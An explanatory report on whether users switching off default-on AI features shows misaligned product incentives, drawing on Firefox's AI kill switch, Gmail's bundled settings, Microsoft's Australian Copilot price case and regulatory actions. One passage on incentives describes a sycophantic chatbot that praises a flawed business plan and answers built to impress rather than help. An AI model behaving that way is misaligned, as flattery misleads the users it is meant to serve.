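# Do opt-outs from AI features reveal misaligned product incentives?

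## What opting out of an AI feature means

An opt-out is a user's act of switching off, hiding or working around an AI feature that was on by default. In recent years software companies have added generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request, to existing products such as search engines, word processors and phones. Often an update installs the feature already switched on. Apple's recent system updates, for instance, turned on Apple Intelligence, a suite of tools that summarise messages and edit writing, according to Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools Like Gemini, Apple Intelligence, Copilot*. Users can turn off the whole suite with one switch in the phone's settings.

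Some people go looking for such a switch, and there is little agreement on what it shows about the product when they do.

Whether a person has opted out of a feature depends partly on its default setting. In *How to remove AI from your life*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, Morgan describes Recall, a Windows 11 feature that can save snapshots of a user's activity. Recall stays off unless the user turns it on while setting up the computer, so a person who declines it has not opted out. Morgan warns that it is easy to agree without realising what Recall does. A person who does this and later switches it off is a borderline case.

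### Five acts that share a name

People use "opting out" for at least five different acts, and each has its own motives and its own costs.

The simplest way to opt out of an AI feature is to switch it off. Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, has a panel called AI Controls that turns off some or all of its AI features. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), reports that about 1% of users turned everything off and 3% turned off particular features. Other companies' switches take more work. To remove Microsoft's assistant Copilot from Word, Excel and PowerPoint, a user with a personal account must untick a box in each program and restart it. Morgan notes that the setting applies only to the device in use, so someone with a laptop and a desktop computer must do this six times. An opt-out's friction is the time, steps and knowledge it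 requires. Knowledge can be the largest part. Support staff at Which? get more questions about removing Copilot from Office programs than about removing any other AI feature.

Switching off memory or personalisation is a narrower act, because the person keeps the chatbot and gives up only the tailoring. Personalisation means adapting an AI model's answers to a stored profile, memory or history of the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail among the material ChatGPT can use. Google recently added an option to disable its Gemini assistant's memory completely, according to Ubergizmo's *Stop Google Gemini From Remembering Everything* (2026). People may switch these features off for privacy, or because they want answers that are not skewed towards what they have said before.

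Opting out of training is a decision about whether a company may later use one's conversations to train its models, which means adjusting them on large amounts of data. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect users' conversations to improve their systems, according to James (2026), *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. ChatGPT's settings let users choose whether their conversations are used for training, according to OpenAI's *What are the Data Controls settings?*. People may have reason to refuse training whether they find AI tools useful or annoying, according to *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A ChatGPT user can also keep a chat out of training and still use the memory feature. OpenAI does not use a temporary chat to improve its models while it remains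 temporary, but the chat can still draw on the user's memories unless the user turns personalisation off before starting, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. People in the United States have no standardised legal right to refuse training, unlike people in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to PolitiFact.

When a company offers no way to turn off an AI feature, some users find a way to hide it. The best-known case is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google search results. Users cannot turn them off, but after running a search they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google sometimes puts the filter in a "More" menu. Consumer Reports also recommends UDM14, a tool that takes users straight to the filtered results.

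Institutions use workarounds too. In *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) report that the Los Angeles school district removed AI Overviews from school-issued devices in November 2026, probably with a third-party tool. The change surprised students and parents. The district enrols half a million students, but a handful of officials made the choice, so it should not be counted as half a million opt-outs. Workarounds can also cause opt-outs to be undercounted, because a company may have no record of a plug-in that hides its feature on a user's own screen.

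The last way to opt out is to leave the product. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, runs a "No AI" search page. *Google Search is sending users to DuckDuckGo to avoid AI search results* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google's AI Overviews apparently began recommending that page to people who searched for phrases such as "no AI". A few weeks earlier, after Google announced an AI overhaul of its search engine, DuckDuckGo's US app installs between 20 and 25 May averaged 18.1% above the previous week's level, according to TechCrunch figures cited in a Chinese news item, *谷歌AI搜索强推引反弹 意外为对手无AI页面引流* (快科技, 2026). This is only weak evidence that people left Google, since a person can install DuckDuckGo's app and keep using Google.

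Sometimes a company's policy makes users give up a product if they refuse one of its features. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* that American schools that restrict AI entirely will also lose Google Search under rules Google plans to introduce in early 2027.

The rest of this report is mainly about switching off a feature and switching off memory. In both cases, a person keeps the product but rejects one part of it, and the company can record the choice. Those records can be used to calculate an opt-out rate, which is the share of users exposed to a feature who opt out of it in a stated period. The report gives less attention to refusing training, which is mostly a judgement about data, and to leaving a product, which a person may do for reasons unrelated to AI.

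### Interests, gains and metrics

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want from what they choose. By that reasoning, whether a user leaves a feature on or switches it off shows whether they want it. The inference is strongest when the user knew there was a choice and could easily act on it. It is weak for someone who has never opened the settings page.

What people choose in the moment can also differ from their considered interests, meaning what they would want from a product if they were informed and had thought about it. Someone may click on every notification and still, on reflection, want fewer of them. Whether a product serves its users depends on their considered interests, which click logs don't directly measure.

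The company has its own interests, such as subscriptions, advertising, lower costs, or customers who stay for years. Rogelberg cites an internal Google presentation from 2020 on the value of introducing schoolchildren to its products: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson said that the documents containing the presentation mischaracterised the company's work. However much influence the presentation had inside Google, the gain it describes would come years after a pupil used the product in a lesson and would not depend on whether the pupil learned anything.

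Gains of that kind are too slow and diffuse to guide weekly decisions, so product teams work towards a metric, a number they can measure now and expect to rise and fall with the company's success. Very often the metric is a measure of engagement, meaning use of the product, such as return visits, messages sent or time spent.

Users' considered interests, the company's gain and the team's metric often align. A translation tool that works well brings people back, which raises engagement, and the company profits from satisfied customers. But the three can also diverge, as an invented example shows.

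Suppose a company sells a chatbot for a flat monthly fee. A typical user asks it ten questions a week and gets a good answer to each in a single exchange. The product team tracks messages sent per user per week, which stands at 10. The team then ends every answer with an offer of something further, such as the one mistake most people make. The typical user accepts four of these offers a week and spends a minute reading each reply. One of the four replies saves the user two minutes later on, and the other three repeat what the user has already read.

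The metric rises 40%, from 10 to 14, and the team records a success. But the user loses two minutes a week, having spent four minutes to save two.

The extra messages bring in no extra fees and cost money to compute, so the company gains only if the habit of replying makes people more likely to renew their subscriptions and those renewals are worth more than the computing. The metric does not measure whether this happens. If it does, the company earns money from a design that leaves its users worse off. That is a misaligned incentive, meaning a reward to the company for a design that does not serve users' considered interests. If renewals stay flat, the company is paying for 40% more messages and getting nothing back. In that case, the metric is at fault, and the company has a selfish reason to replace it. A better metric would not fix a misaligned incentive, because the company would still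 profit from the closing offers.

Suppose the company adds a switch for the closing offers but puts it four menus deep and labels it "Richer answers". This begins to look like a deceptive design pattern, or dark pattern, which is an interface choice that steers users towards what benefits the company and against their own intentions. Friction alone does not prove deception, since a setting can be hard to find because nobody gave it much thought, so investigators need criteria. For *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, listed design elements that it considers manipulative in opt-out processes and checked 38 companies for them, including 15 data brokers.

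Some designs that serve users badly are pleasant to use. A sycophantic model agrees or praises when it should correct or doubt, as when a chatbot calls a business plan excellent despite an error in the arithmetic. More broadly, a model may produce answers that impress users at first sight through praise, length or confidence, whatever their worth. Users who enjoy the praise have no obvious reason to look for a way to turn it off, and a product is unlikely to offer a setting for it. Opt-outs may therefore be rarest where a design most damages what users would want on reflection, which makes it hard to rely on them as a warning.

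### Two questions

If 20 of the chatbot's 1,000 users switch off the closing offers in the first month, the opt-out rate is 2%. The company can see that rate and the message count, but not how many minutes users lost or saved.

On one reading, the opt-outs expose bad incentives. The 20 people who opted out noticed a problem that also affects the other 980, and the company keeps the offers running because they raise its metrics. On another reading, the opt-outs reflect different tastes. Some people like short answers, most find the extra suggestions worth a minute of their time, and the company does nothing wrong by suiting the majority and letting the minority opt out.

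The figure may also hold too little information to tell. A 2% rate could mean that only 40 of the 1,000 users ever opened the page with the switch and half of them used it, or that all 1,000 saw it on their first day and 980 kept the offers. The rate is even harder to interpret when one switch controls several things. Gmail has a setting that turns off nearly everything related to AI, but Consumer Reports warns that it also disables the spelling and grammar check, so a person who leaves the setting on may care only about the spelling.

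An opt-out is one kind of user signal, which is any recorded user behaviour, such as a thumbs-up or a reply, that someone takes as evidence about quality. A company can use opt-outs as an evaluation signal, which helps people judge a model or product but which nobody optimises for directly. For example, the chatbot team might review the opt-out rate every month and investigate when it jumps. A company can also use opt-outs as a training signal, which it optimises the model to increase or decrease. The team would then adjust the chatbot until fewer people switched the offers off, and it could do this by making the offers more useful or merely by making them harder to resist.

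Knowing whether opt-outs reveal misaligned incentives does not settle how to respond to them. A jump in opt-outs after an update could be worth investigating even if it is not evidence of the company's motives. Strong evidence of bad motives, meanwhile, would not be enough to make the opt-out rate a safe target for training.

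## The case that opt-outs expose products built for the company's metrics

Critics of default-on AI argue that a company can switch a feature on for millions of people in one update, while each person who dislikes it must work out how to switch it off. The user loses time, and sometimes loses useful functions or pays more. The company gets higher AI usage, and sometimes more revenue or data. They conclude that the company built the product around its own gains, and that the people who opt out are those who noticed and had the patience to act.

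This argument rests more on how hard the feature is to switch off than on its being on by default. Switching on a useful feature for everyone can help people who would never have found it. But making it hard to switch off affects only users who have decided against it, and keeps some of them in the company's usage figures. On this view, a low opt-out rate is no defence, because the obstacles to opting out help keep it low.

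### How products push AI

*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) documents how software companies steer people towards AI. Over four months from September 2024, the researchers, based in France, collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of AI-related changes in 53 software interfaces. They took examples from software they used themselves, asked friends and colleagues for more, and put out open calls on the social network Mastodon. They kept only features labelled as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI. They then sorted the examples into recurring strategies and compared these with a published classification of deceptive design patterns.

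Many products gave AI the best space on the screen. In Notion, a note-taking program, AI features took up nearly a third of the toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar and pop-up hints, and again whenever a user selected text. Some products also exempted AI from rules that applied to other features. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the conversation list and did not let users remove it, while neglected chats with friends moved down the list.

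Other designs got in the way of what people were trying to do. Pressing the space bar in Notion could open the AI assistant, whereas other commands required a slash, so it was easy to open the assistant by accident. Qwant, a French search engine, put its web results below a large box of AI-generated text.

Several companies switched on AI in their products without asking users. Strava, an app for tracking exercise, began adding AI comments to users' activities and gave users no way to turn them off. Where users could refuse a feature, they could often do so only temporarily, because the button was labelled "maybe later" instead of "no". The researchers also criticise how AI features are presented, such as with sparkle icons and names like "Copilot". They argue that presenting software as magic or as a devoted assistant distracts from its weaknesses.

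The study shows that these designs exist in well-known products, but not how common they are. The researchers acknowledge that their sample is not representative, so they give no percentages. People who answer a call for examples will probably send in the changes that annoyed them. The collection also contains no launches of ordinary features, so it can't show that companies push AI harder than they would a new video tool.

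The strongest examples are therefore comparisons within one product. Notion let users delete every other property of a new database, but let them only "ignore" the AI summary in the same menu.

Beignon and colleagues accept that users generally know they are using AI, so the designs are not deceptive in the usual sense. They do not allege deliberate harm, and they chose not to study the motives of companies or designers. They consider AI a bad default partly because it uses so much energy. Someone who does not share that concern could accept all their observations and still think some of these defaults serve users well.

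### What it costs to leave Gmail's AI

Opting out of AI features in Gmail can take more than a few minutes. Google enrolled users automatically when it added Gemini to the service, and a journalist who tried to remove it for a whole newsroom found the process confusing, according to 404 Media's *Opting Out of Gmail's Gemini AI Summaries Is a Mess*. Switching off "smart features" across a Google account requires changing three settings, according to the University of Michigan's *Google* help page.

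Those settings control more than Gemini and the spelling check. A user who turns them all off also loses the tabs that separate personal mail from promotions and social media notices, so all their email arrives in one list, as PiunikaWeb (2025) explains. Gmail also stops suggesting how to finish sentences.

This bundling has an innocent explanation. The main setting determines whether Google may use the content of a person's mail and chats to personalise those services. Sorting mail and summarising it both require access to that content, so a single permission makes some sense. But Google has already split one of its older controls into two, which suggests that it could separate the tabs from the summaries.

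Gemini's own privacy settings involve a similar trade-off. Ars Technica (April 2026) reported that people who refuse data collection can run into dark patterns. According to a summary by NeuronFeed, users who want to stop Google from training on their Gemini chats must also give up their chat history.

### A price rise and a hidden plan

The most detailed evidence of what a company can gain comes from Australia. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 plans for home users there and announced higher prices from each subscriber's next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* by the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator.

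Microsoft emailed about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. It did not mention in its two emails, or in the blog post announcing the change, that subscribers could keep their old plan without Copilot at the old price. To find this option, called "Classic", a subscriber had to select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page.

The regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, accusing it of misleading customers. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which sets out its case for the court, Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan so that fewer people would choose it and more would take up Copilot. The regulator also alleges that Microsoft knew many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. These allegations match the critics' argument that the company expected opt-outs and designed the process to prevent them.

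Subscribers on the new plans paid A$40 to A$60 more a year, depending on the plan and whether they paid monthly. If all 2.7 million had renewed at the higher prices, Microsoft would have collected an extra A$108 million to A$162 million a year. That is 1% to 2% of Microsoft Australia's annual revenue, which was about A$9.2 billion according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks. The actual gain must have been smaller, because some subscribers found the Classic plan, and because Copilot costs money to run.

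Microsoft admits that the emails and the blog post left out the Classic plan, but denies that this was misleading. According to Maddocks, the company argues in its defence that subscribers pay for software that keeps changing, and that Copilot was another improvement. It describes Classic as a temporary "retention offer", without further AI updates, for people who had already started to cancel. It also points out that its emails told subscribers how to manage or cancel their plans, and that a blog post in January 2025 did mention Classic.

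Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle in court. Australian judges ask what impression a message would leave on an ordinary consumer, and the emails seemed to offer only a choice between paying more and cancelling. By 20 July 2026 Microsoft had filed its defence, but the court had not ruled. The company had also apologised and offered refunds to eligible customers who switched to Classic by the end of 2025, according to AllMind.

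Because the court will focus on that impression, the regulator could win without proving why Microsoft left Classic out. But Microsoft describes the page as a retention offer, so it can't also say that the page ended up in the cancellation process by accident. Microsoft placed the cheaper plan where only customers who were cancelling would see it, and the dispute is over whether it should have told the others.

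The motive may have had more to do with price than with AI. Any subscription business can profit by keeping its best offer for people who are about to leave. Copilot gave Microsoft a reason to charge more. The company said these were its first price increases for the two plans in Australia in about a decade, apart from currency adjustments. Still, Microsoft offered the old price only without Copilot, so a subscriber who did not find that option paid for the AI as well.

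### Data, usage figures and market position

Companies can also gain from default-on AI that costs users nothing extra, for example by using their data. When smart features are on, Google may use people's data to improve them, which can benefit users too. Google says that processing aggregated Gmail data helped it develop the tool that suggests how to finish a sentence. If a user switches the features off, Google stops using that person's data for this purpose, though it may keep what it has already learned. TechSpot reports that Google denies using Gmail content to train its AI models.

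Companies also benefit from higher usage figures, because those that spend heavily on AI need to show investors that people use it. On an earnings call in July 2025, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google's AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users. Google gives people no way to switch these summaries off, so the count includes people who would have refused them. A company could also inflate its figures in smaller ways. If Notion counted every opening of its assistant as a use, opening it by accident with the space bar would add to the total.

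Investors pay attention to companies' claims about their AI success. Microsoft shareholders have sued the company, alleging that its leaders routinely promoted the success of its AI products while it was falling behind other developers, according to Law360's *Microsoft Heads Accused Of Lying To Investors On AI Strategy*. The allegation is unproven and isn't about default settings, but it suggests why a product team might feel pressure to show high user numbers, whether or not those users chose the feature.

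Defaults can also protect a company's position in the market. Morgan, in *Google Gemini is accessing your data*, notes that Gemini comes preinstalled on some phones and is often the default assistant. Santesteban, writing about Google's search monopoly, argues that defaults may matter more for AI search than for traditional search, because each session gives the default provider data to learn from and an early lead can grow. If he is right, a company has reason to switch its AI on for everyone even when the feature earns nothing at first.

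Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) is looking into this kind of advantage. It will decide by February 2027 whether to give Microsoft a special status that would bring its business software under closer regulation. The investigation covers the Copilot features in Office programs for businesses and public bodies, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. The CMA has not yet established that Microsoft uses Copilot to shut out competitors.

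### What the law covers

Two European authorities opened investigations in 2026 into the same Microsoft 365 changes. In June the Italian Competition Authority (2026) said that Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to a more expensive plan unless they withdrew, without making it clear enough that the plan now included AI. The authority is considering whether this was an "aggressive practice", meaning one that unduly restricts consumers' freedom of choice. The British case, which the CMA opened on 27 July, concerns whether customers received clear information about their options and the difference in cost before they renewed (*Microsoft*, 2026). The CMA has made no finding and plans to publish an update by the end of the year.

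These cases are mainly about what Microsoft told its customers. The Italian investigation comes closest to challenging a default, but that default is a higher price. None of the three authorities argues that a company breaks the law simply by switching on an AI feature.

European Union law has broader rules on deceptive design. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from building interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed choices. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which describes a social network better than a word processor or private email. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer and data protection laws already cover, so those laws are more likely to decide a dispute about Copilot or Gmail. The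 EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI techniques only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and a hard-to-find switch would rarely meet that test.

Data protection law may already have changed some defaults. Google leaves its smart features off by default for people in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. In the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, it relies on users' consent as the legal basis for personalising its services with their content. The features are much the same elsewhere, so Google switches them on by default there by choice, not out of technical necessity.

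In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by its benefits. A company with a working off switch can argue that consumers could have avoided the injury by using it.

A similar point helped Google in a privacy lawsuit, *Thele v. Google*. Two users complained that Google had once asked people to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but later turned it on by default. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because they had not shown that Gemini had used their own data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). She gave them 21 days to file an amended complaint. She also found that they could not seek an order against future harm,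 partly because they could remove the risk by disabling the feature (Wen, 2026).

The ruling shows that an off switch can have legal value to a company even if few customers find it. People who sue over a setting know it exists, but many other users may not. The ruling did not settle whether the default was lawful.

A company with a monopoly could also face a challenge under American competition law over how it builds AI into a dominant product. Microsoft defended building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows as a product improvement, and a court held that a monopolist's design choices are not automatically lawful, according to JOLT Digest. The challenger would have to show harm to competition, which is different from showing that users dislike the feature.

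### From design to motive

A large button or a welcome message is weak evidence of a bad motive. Companies promote almost everything new, and people can't judge a tool they have never noticed. Beignon and colleagues themselves suggest that some designers may want to make AI accessible to a wider public. A design can also benefit a company and burden its users even if nobody intended that.

However, if promotion served only to introduce a feature, it should fade as people became familiar with it. Tech Policy Press' *Google's new era for AI search may threaten democracy* describes the opposite tendency, with experimental features becoming defaults over time. The complaint in *Thele* alleges that Gemini followed a similar path. Making a feature the default could still be innocent if the trial had shown that most people found it useful.

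Neglect better explains many awkward opt-outs than intent does. Someone has to design, build and test an off switch, and a team with a launch date may leave that work until later. According to NeuronFeed, Ars Technica reporters looked for a link to Gemini's privacy controls on the page where Google keeps similar controls for Maps and Search. A Google representative told them the link should be there, but they could not find it on any of the accounts they checked, which looks more like a mistake than a deliberate choice.

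Neglect can still follow the company's incentives. A team quickly notices and repairs a broken sign-up button because it lowers the usage figures, but a missing off switch does not lower them and may even raise them. Over time, the product will become easy to start using and hard to leave, even though nobody decided that it should.

Some critics therefore consider intent irrelevant. Marie Potel of Fair Patterns, a company that develops tools to detect predatory design, told Ars Technica that what matters is whether a design respects users' autonomy. In the same interview, however, she accused Google of hiding privacy settings to deter people, which is a separate accusation that requires evidence of intent.

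The claim that incentives are misaligned falls between these two positions. It requires evidence about both the company's gain and users' considered interests, but it doesn't require a plot. The Copilot case is good evidence that the company gained. Subscribers who would have chosen Classic lost money, but those who came to value Copilot may have been content to pay, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how large each group was.

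Several kinds of evidence would help to separate deliberate obstruction from neglect and ordinary promotion:

- Internal records could show whether a team tested different places for the off switch and chose the one that fewest people found. Lawsuits such as the Australian one can bring records like these to light.
- Researchers could compare how hard it is to switch off AI features and other features that the same product introduced at about the same time. Neglect should make both awkward to remove, whereas a plan to protect AI usage should affect mainly the AI features.
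- A company's response to complaints is informative too. Neglect becomes a less convincing excuse if the company knows about an obstacle and leaves it in place for a year while it redesigns the rest of the menu.

Google could estimate how much the use of its smart features depends on the default by comparing people in Britain, who have to switch them on, with people in the United States, who have to switch them off. If 90% of Americans had the features on but only 15% of Britons did, the default would probably account for most of the American figure, though other differences between the two countries might explain part of the gap. If the shares were 90% and 80%, it would be much harder to argue that Google was imposing something people did not want.

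Microsoft's refund offer could provide a similar test. If a large share of eligible subscribers moved to Classic once they heard about it, that would strengthen the regulator's claim that many would have chosen it all along. Some would have switched just for the money, so Microsoft would also need to check how often the subscribers who switched had used Copilot beforehand.

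## The case that low opt-out rates show features people accept

Defenders of default-on AI point to how many people leave it on. If a product has a clear off switch and hardly anyone uses it, the simplest explanation is that most users like the feature or at least don't mind it. The switch is there for the few who have different tastes.

Critics argue that obstacles keep opt-out rates low. That is plausible for Gmail or Microsoft 365, but less so for Firefox. In 2026, Mozilla gave the browser a single switch for all its AI features, publicised it and promised to stop prompting anyone who used it. The result is the defenders' best evidence that users accept these features.

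### Firefox's kill switch

In a blog post on 16 December 2025, Enzor-DeMeo introduced himself as Mozilla's chief executive. He wrote that AI should always be a choice but that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser", and many users objected to that phrase. Futurism's *AI Kill Switch Engaged* quotes one user who had returned to Firefox because it was "the last AI-free browser" and another who warned that the plan would push people to alternatives. Maruccia's *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback* describes an open letter arguing that Firefox needed AI less than it needed leaders who listened to its users. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* reports that Enzor-DeMeo responded on Reddit by promising that Firefox would get "a real kill switch" in the first quarter of 2026.

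Mozilla released it on 24 February 2026, ten weeks after the blog post. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features it covered at launch:

- translation of web pages
- automatic descriptions of images in PDFs
- suggested groups of tabs
- previews that show a page's key points before the user opens a link
- a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude

A user can block all of Firefox's AI features by opening the settings, selecting "AI Controls" and clicking "Block AI enhancements". This also blocks future AI features and the pop-ups that promote them, and it stays in effect after updates. Users can also block features one at a time, or block everything and then restore the ones they want. In Thurrott's *Ajit Varma on the Future of Firefox and the Open Web*, Varma, the head of Firefox, said that Mozilla had run usability tests and added, "We don't do dark patterns".

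"Almost nobody used it," Enzor-DeMeo wrote of Firefox's AI kill switch in August, six months after its release. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* counts the 1% of users who turned off all AI separately from the 3% who turned off particular features, so about 96% changed nothing. The article puts Firefox's monthly users at around 200 million. If the percentages hold for all of them, about 2 million people turned off all AI and another 6 million turned off particular features.

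People were more likely to turn off features that "felt closer to generative AI" than to turn off translation, according to Enzor-DeMeo, who gives no figures for individual features. This fits the idea that opt-outs reflect taste. Someone who no longer trusted Mozilla would have reason to block everything, but three times as many people turned off only particular features as blocked everything.

The preference for translation may partly reflect the layout of the page. Thurrott explains that Mozilla put translation first in the list of features that people can restore after blocking everything, because many users miss it. How familiar and useful a feature is may matter more than the technology behind it. Enzor-DeMeo describes translation as machine learning, whereas Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* describes it as generative AI.

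The figures probably miss some opt-outs. Mozilla tracks the switch through telemetry, the usage reports that Firefox sends automatically, and began recording changes to individual features only in version 149, according to Mozilla's *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* (2026). Users can turn telemetry off, as Mozilla's *Data Collection* explains, and those who do may be more likely to refuse AI. But the opt-out rate would still be low unless the figures missed a very large number of opt-outs. If 5% of users sent no telemetry and a fifth of them blocked all AI, compared with 1% of everyone else, the true rate would be about 2%, double the reported figure but still very low.

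A more serious problem is that Firefox gave people little to refuse. During the backlash, Mozilla developer Jake Archibald promised that all the AI features would be opt-in, and Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) reports that they were at launch. Mozilla's help page distinguishes "available" features, which users can see and try, from "enabled" ones, which users have opted in to. For many people, leaving the switch alone meant putting up with a few extra buttons and suggestions. Blocking a feature that is only on offer is a borderline case of opting out. The low rate suggests that few people mind being offered AI, but they might react differently to AI that runs without being asked, such as a summary above their search results.

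### Who was left to count

Firefox's users are not typical. The browser held more than a quarter of the American desktop market in 2011, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Firefox wants to be the anti-Chrome browser for the AI era*, but now has just over 2% of the browser market, compared with 70% for Google's Chrome. Most people who still use Firefox chose it over the browser that came with their device, often for privacy.

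If only 4% of such a wary group switched anything off, the share among ordinary users might be even lower, which could strengthen the defenders' case.

But the people who disliked AI most may have left before Mozilla could count them. The switch arrived ten weeks after the backlash began, when rivals were already marketing their browsers as free of AI. If 2 million people had left over the issue, as many as later blocked all AI features, Firefox would have lost only 1% of its users, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary turnover.

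The switch may also have reassured people who never used it. Enzor-DeMeo concludes that being able to opt out matters most to users, and Varma considers having the choice more important than whether people use it. If they are right, some people left Firefox's AI in place because they knew they could remove it at any time, and they would not be as patient with a product that lacked such a switch.

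Enzor-DeMeo himself warns against taking the low opt-out rates as a sign that people love AI, which he calls "another mistake". He accurately cites figures from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), questioned 5,119 American adults in the week before Mozilla released the switch. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew had changed the wording of the question in between. The share with little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly was 59% in both years.

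Defenders can find support in the same survey. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users reported a benefit and one in ten reported harm. People can distrust an industry and still find its products useful, as many do with banks.

However, the survey also suggests how much indifference an opt-out rate can miss. 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and the rest were unsure. Even if Google offered a switch for these summaries, many of the 30% might never use it, because scrolling past takes a second. A feature could have an opt-out rate of 1% while a third of its users ignored it. Those users would accept the feature only in the sense that it doesn't bother them enough to turn it off.

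### Defaults and discovery

A common defence of turning features on by default is that it helps people find useful ones. Someone who lands on a web page in Korean may be glad of an offer to translate it, but is unlikely to have searched the settings for a translation tool beforehand. If companies left every new feature off, people who know least about software would be the most likely to miss out. Switching a feature on also lets people judge it from experience. Firefox users who block all AI may then find that they miss translation, which they could not have learned from a description.

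But if a company assumes that its users are too busy to discover a helpful feature, it can't also treat their failure to switch one off as approval.

It is unclear how many Firefox users knew about AI Controls. The technology press covered the switch widely, but most of the browser's 200 million users probably don't follow such news. Neither Enzor-DeMeo nor The Next Web says how many people opened the page that contains the switch. More than six months after the release, Mozilla was still explaining it in *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox*, which suggests the company did not expect everyone to have heard of it.

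People can also discover a feature without having it turned on by default. A company can show them a new feature once, let them try it and ask whether they want to keep it. Firefox's "available" setting is similar, since it makes a feature visible without starting it. The argument from discovery is therefore a good reason to put a feature where people will notice it, but a weaker reason to run it before they agree.

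### Competition and protest

Defenders can concede that companies sometimes choose the wrong defaults and still argue that rivals and angry users will correct the mistakes. "Competition is good, and people will choose," Varma told Thurrott.

The browser market offers some support. During the backlash, the developers of Waterfox, a Firefox-based browser, promised never to include a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. Maruccia reports that the developer of Pale Moon, another browser, ruled out AI features for the near future. In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) says Waterfox has kept to its position, but he complains that some users now expect it to oppose all AI.

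Other software makers have noticed the same demand. Singh (2026), in *The next premium feature in tech might be the absence of AI*, cites Obsidian, a note-taking program that leaves AI to optional add-ons. He expects freedom from AI to become a selling point, as freedom from advertising did for Netflix and YouTube Premium. In a poll on the same page, 64% of voters wanted fewer AI features and 2% wanted more. But 104 people voted, and an article about avoiding AI probably attracted readers who already wanted to avoid it.

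Singh's comparison with advertising also works against the defenders. Millions of people put up with adverts on YouTube because avoiding them costs money, so their watching doesn't show that they like the adverts. If products without AI become a premium option, many people will stay with the standard version for the same reason.

Competition works best where switching is easy. Anyone can install a different browser in a few minutes, but an employee can't replace the meeting software their employer has chosen. People who dislike the AI in Chrome can switch to Firefox, but their leaving may have little effect on Google, and Firefox's small market share limits how much pressure it can put on larger rivals.

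Protest can get a feature withdrawn within days. On 7 July 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image. One feature let people create images using public Instagram accounts, and Meta had opted those accounts in automatically, according to *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI photo feature after social media backlash* (Calabrese, 2026). *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the critics included a Hollywood union. The actor Hannah Einbinder pointed out that the feature was on by default and urged people to disable it, according to *Meta scraps AI image feature after privacy backlash* (The News International, 2026). Meta withdrew the feature after three days.

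Microsoft also gave way to complaints that month. Moore (2026), in *Microsoft makes major AI U-turn following user revolt*, reports that the company said it would let users of Teams, its meeting and workplace chat program, turn off Copilot and two other AI tools, Facilitator and Recap.

These cases show that protest can force even very large companies to change a default. They are weaker evidence that low opt-out rates mean acceptance, because neither company was responding to a high opt-out rate. Meta had only three days of data. Teams users initially had no way to switch the feature off, so its opt-out rate was zero despite the discontent that led Microsoft to add the switches.

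Meta's feature also posed a risk to people who never used it. Users who made images might have enjoyed the tool, but any harm would fall on the people in the photographs. Even a very popular feature can be a bad default if it harms people other than its users.

Companies may reverse features in response to publicity more than harm. The Instagram feature was easy to explain in a headline, and it threatened people who make their living from their faces and have a union to speak for them. A chatbot that wastes two minutes of each user's week is unlikely to provoke an actor or a union, even if the total loss across millions of users is larger. Successful protests are also easier to find than failed ones, because the press is more likely to report that a company changed a feature than that it ignored complaints. A fairer test would start with a list of complaints about default-on features, rate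 how much harm each feature did, and check whether harm or press coverage better predicted which features companies changed.

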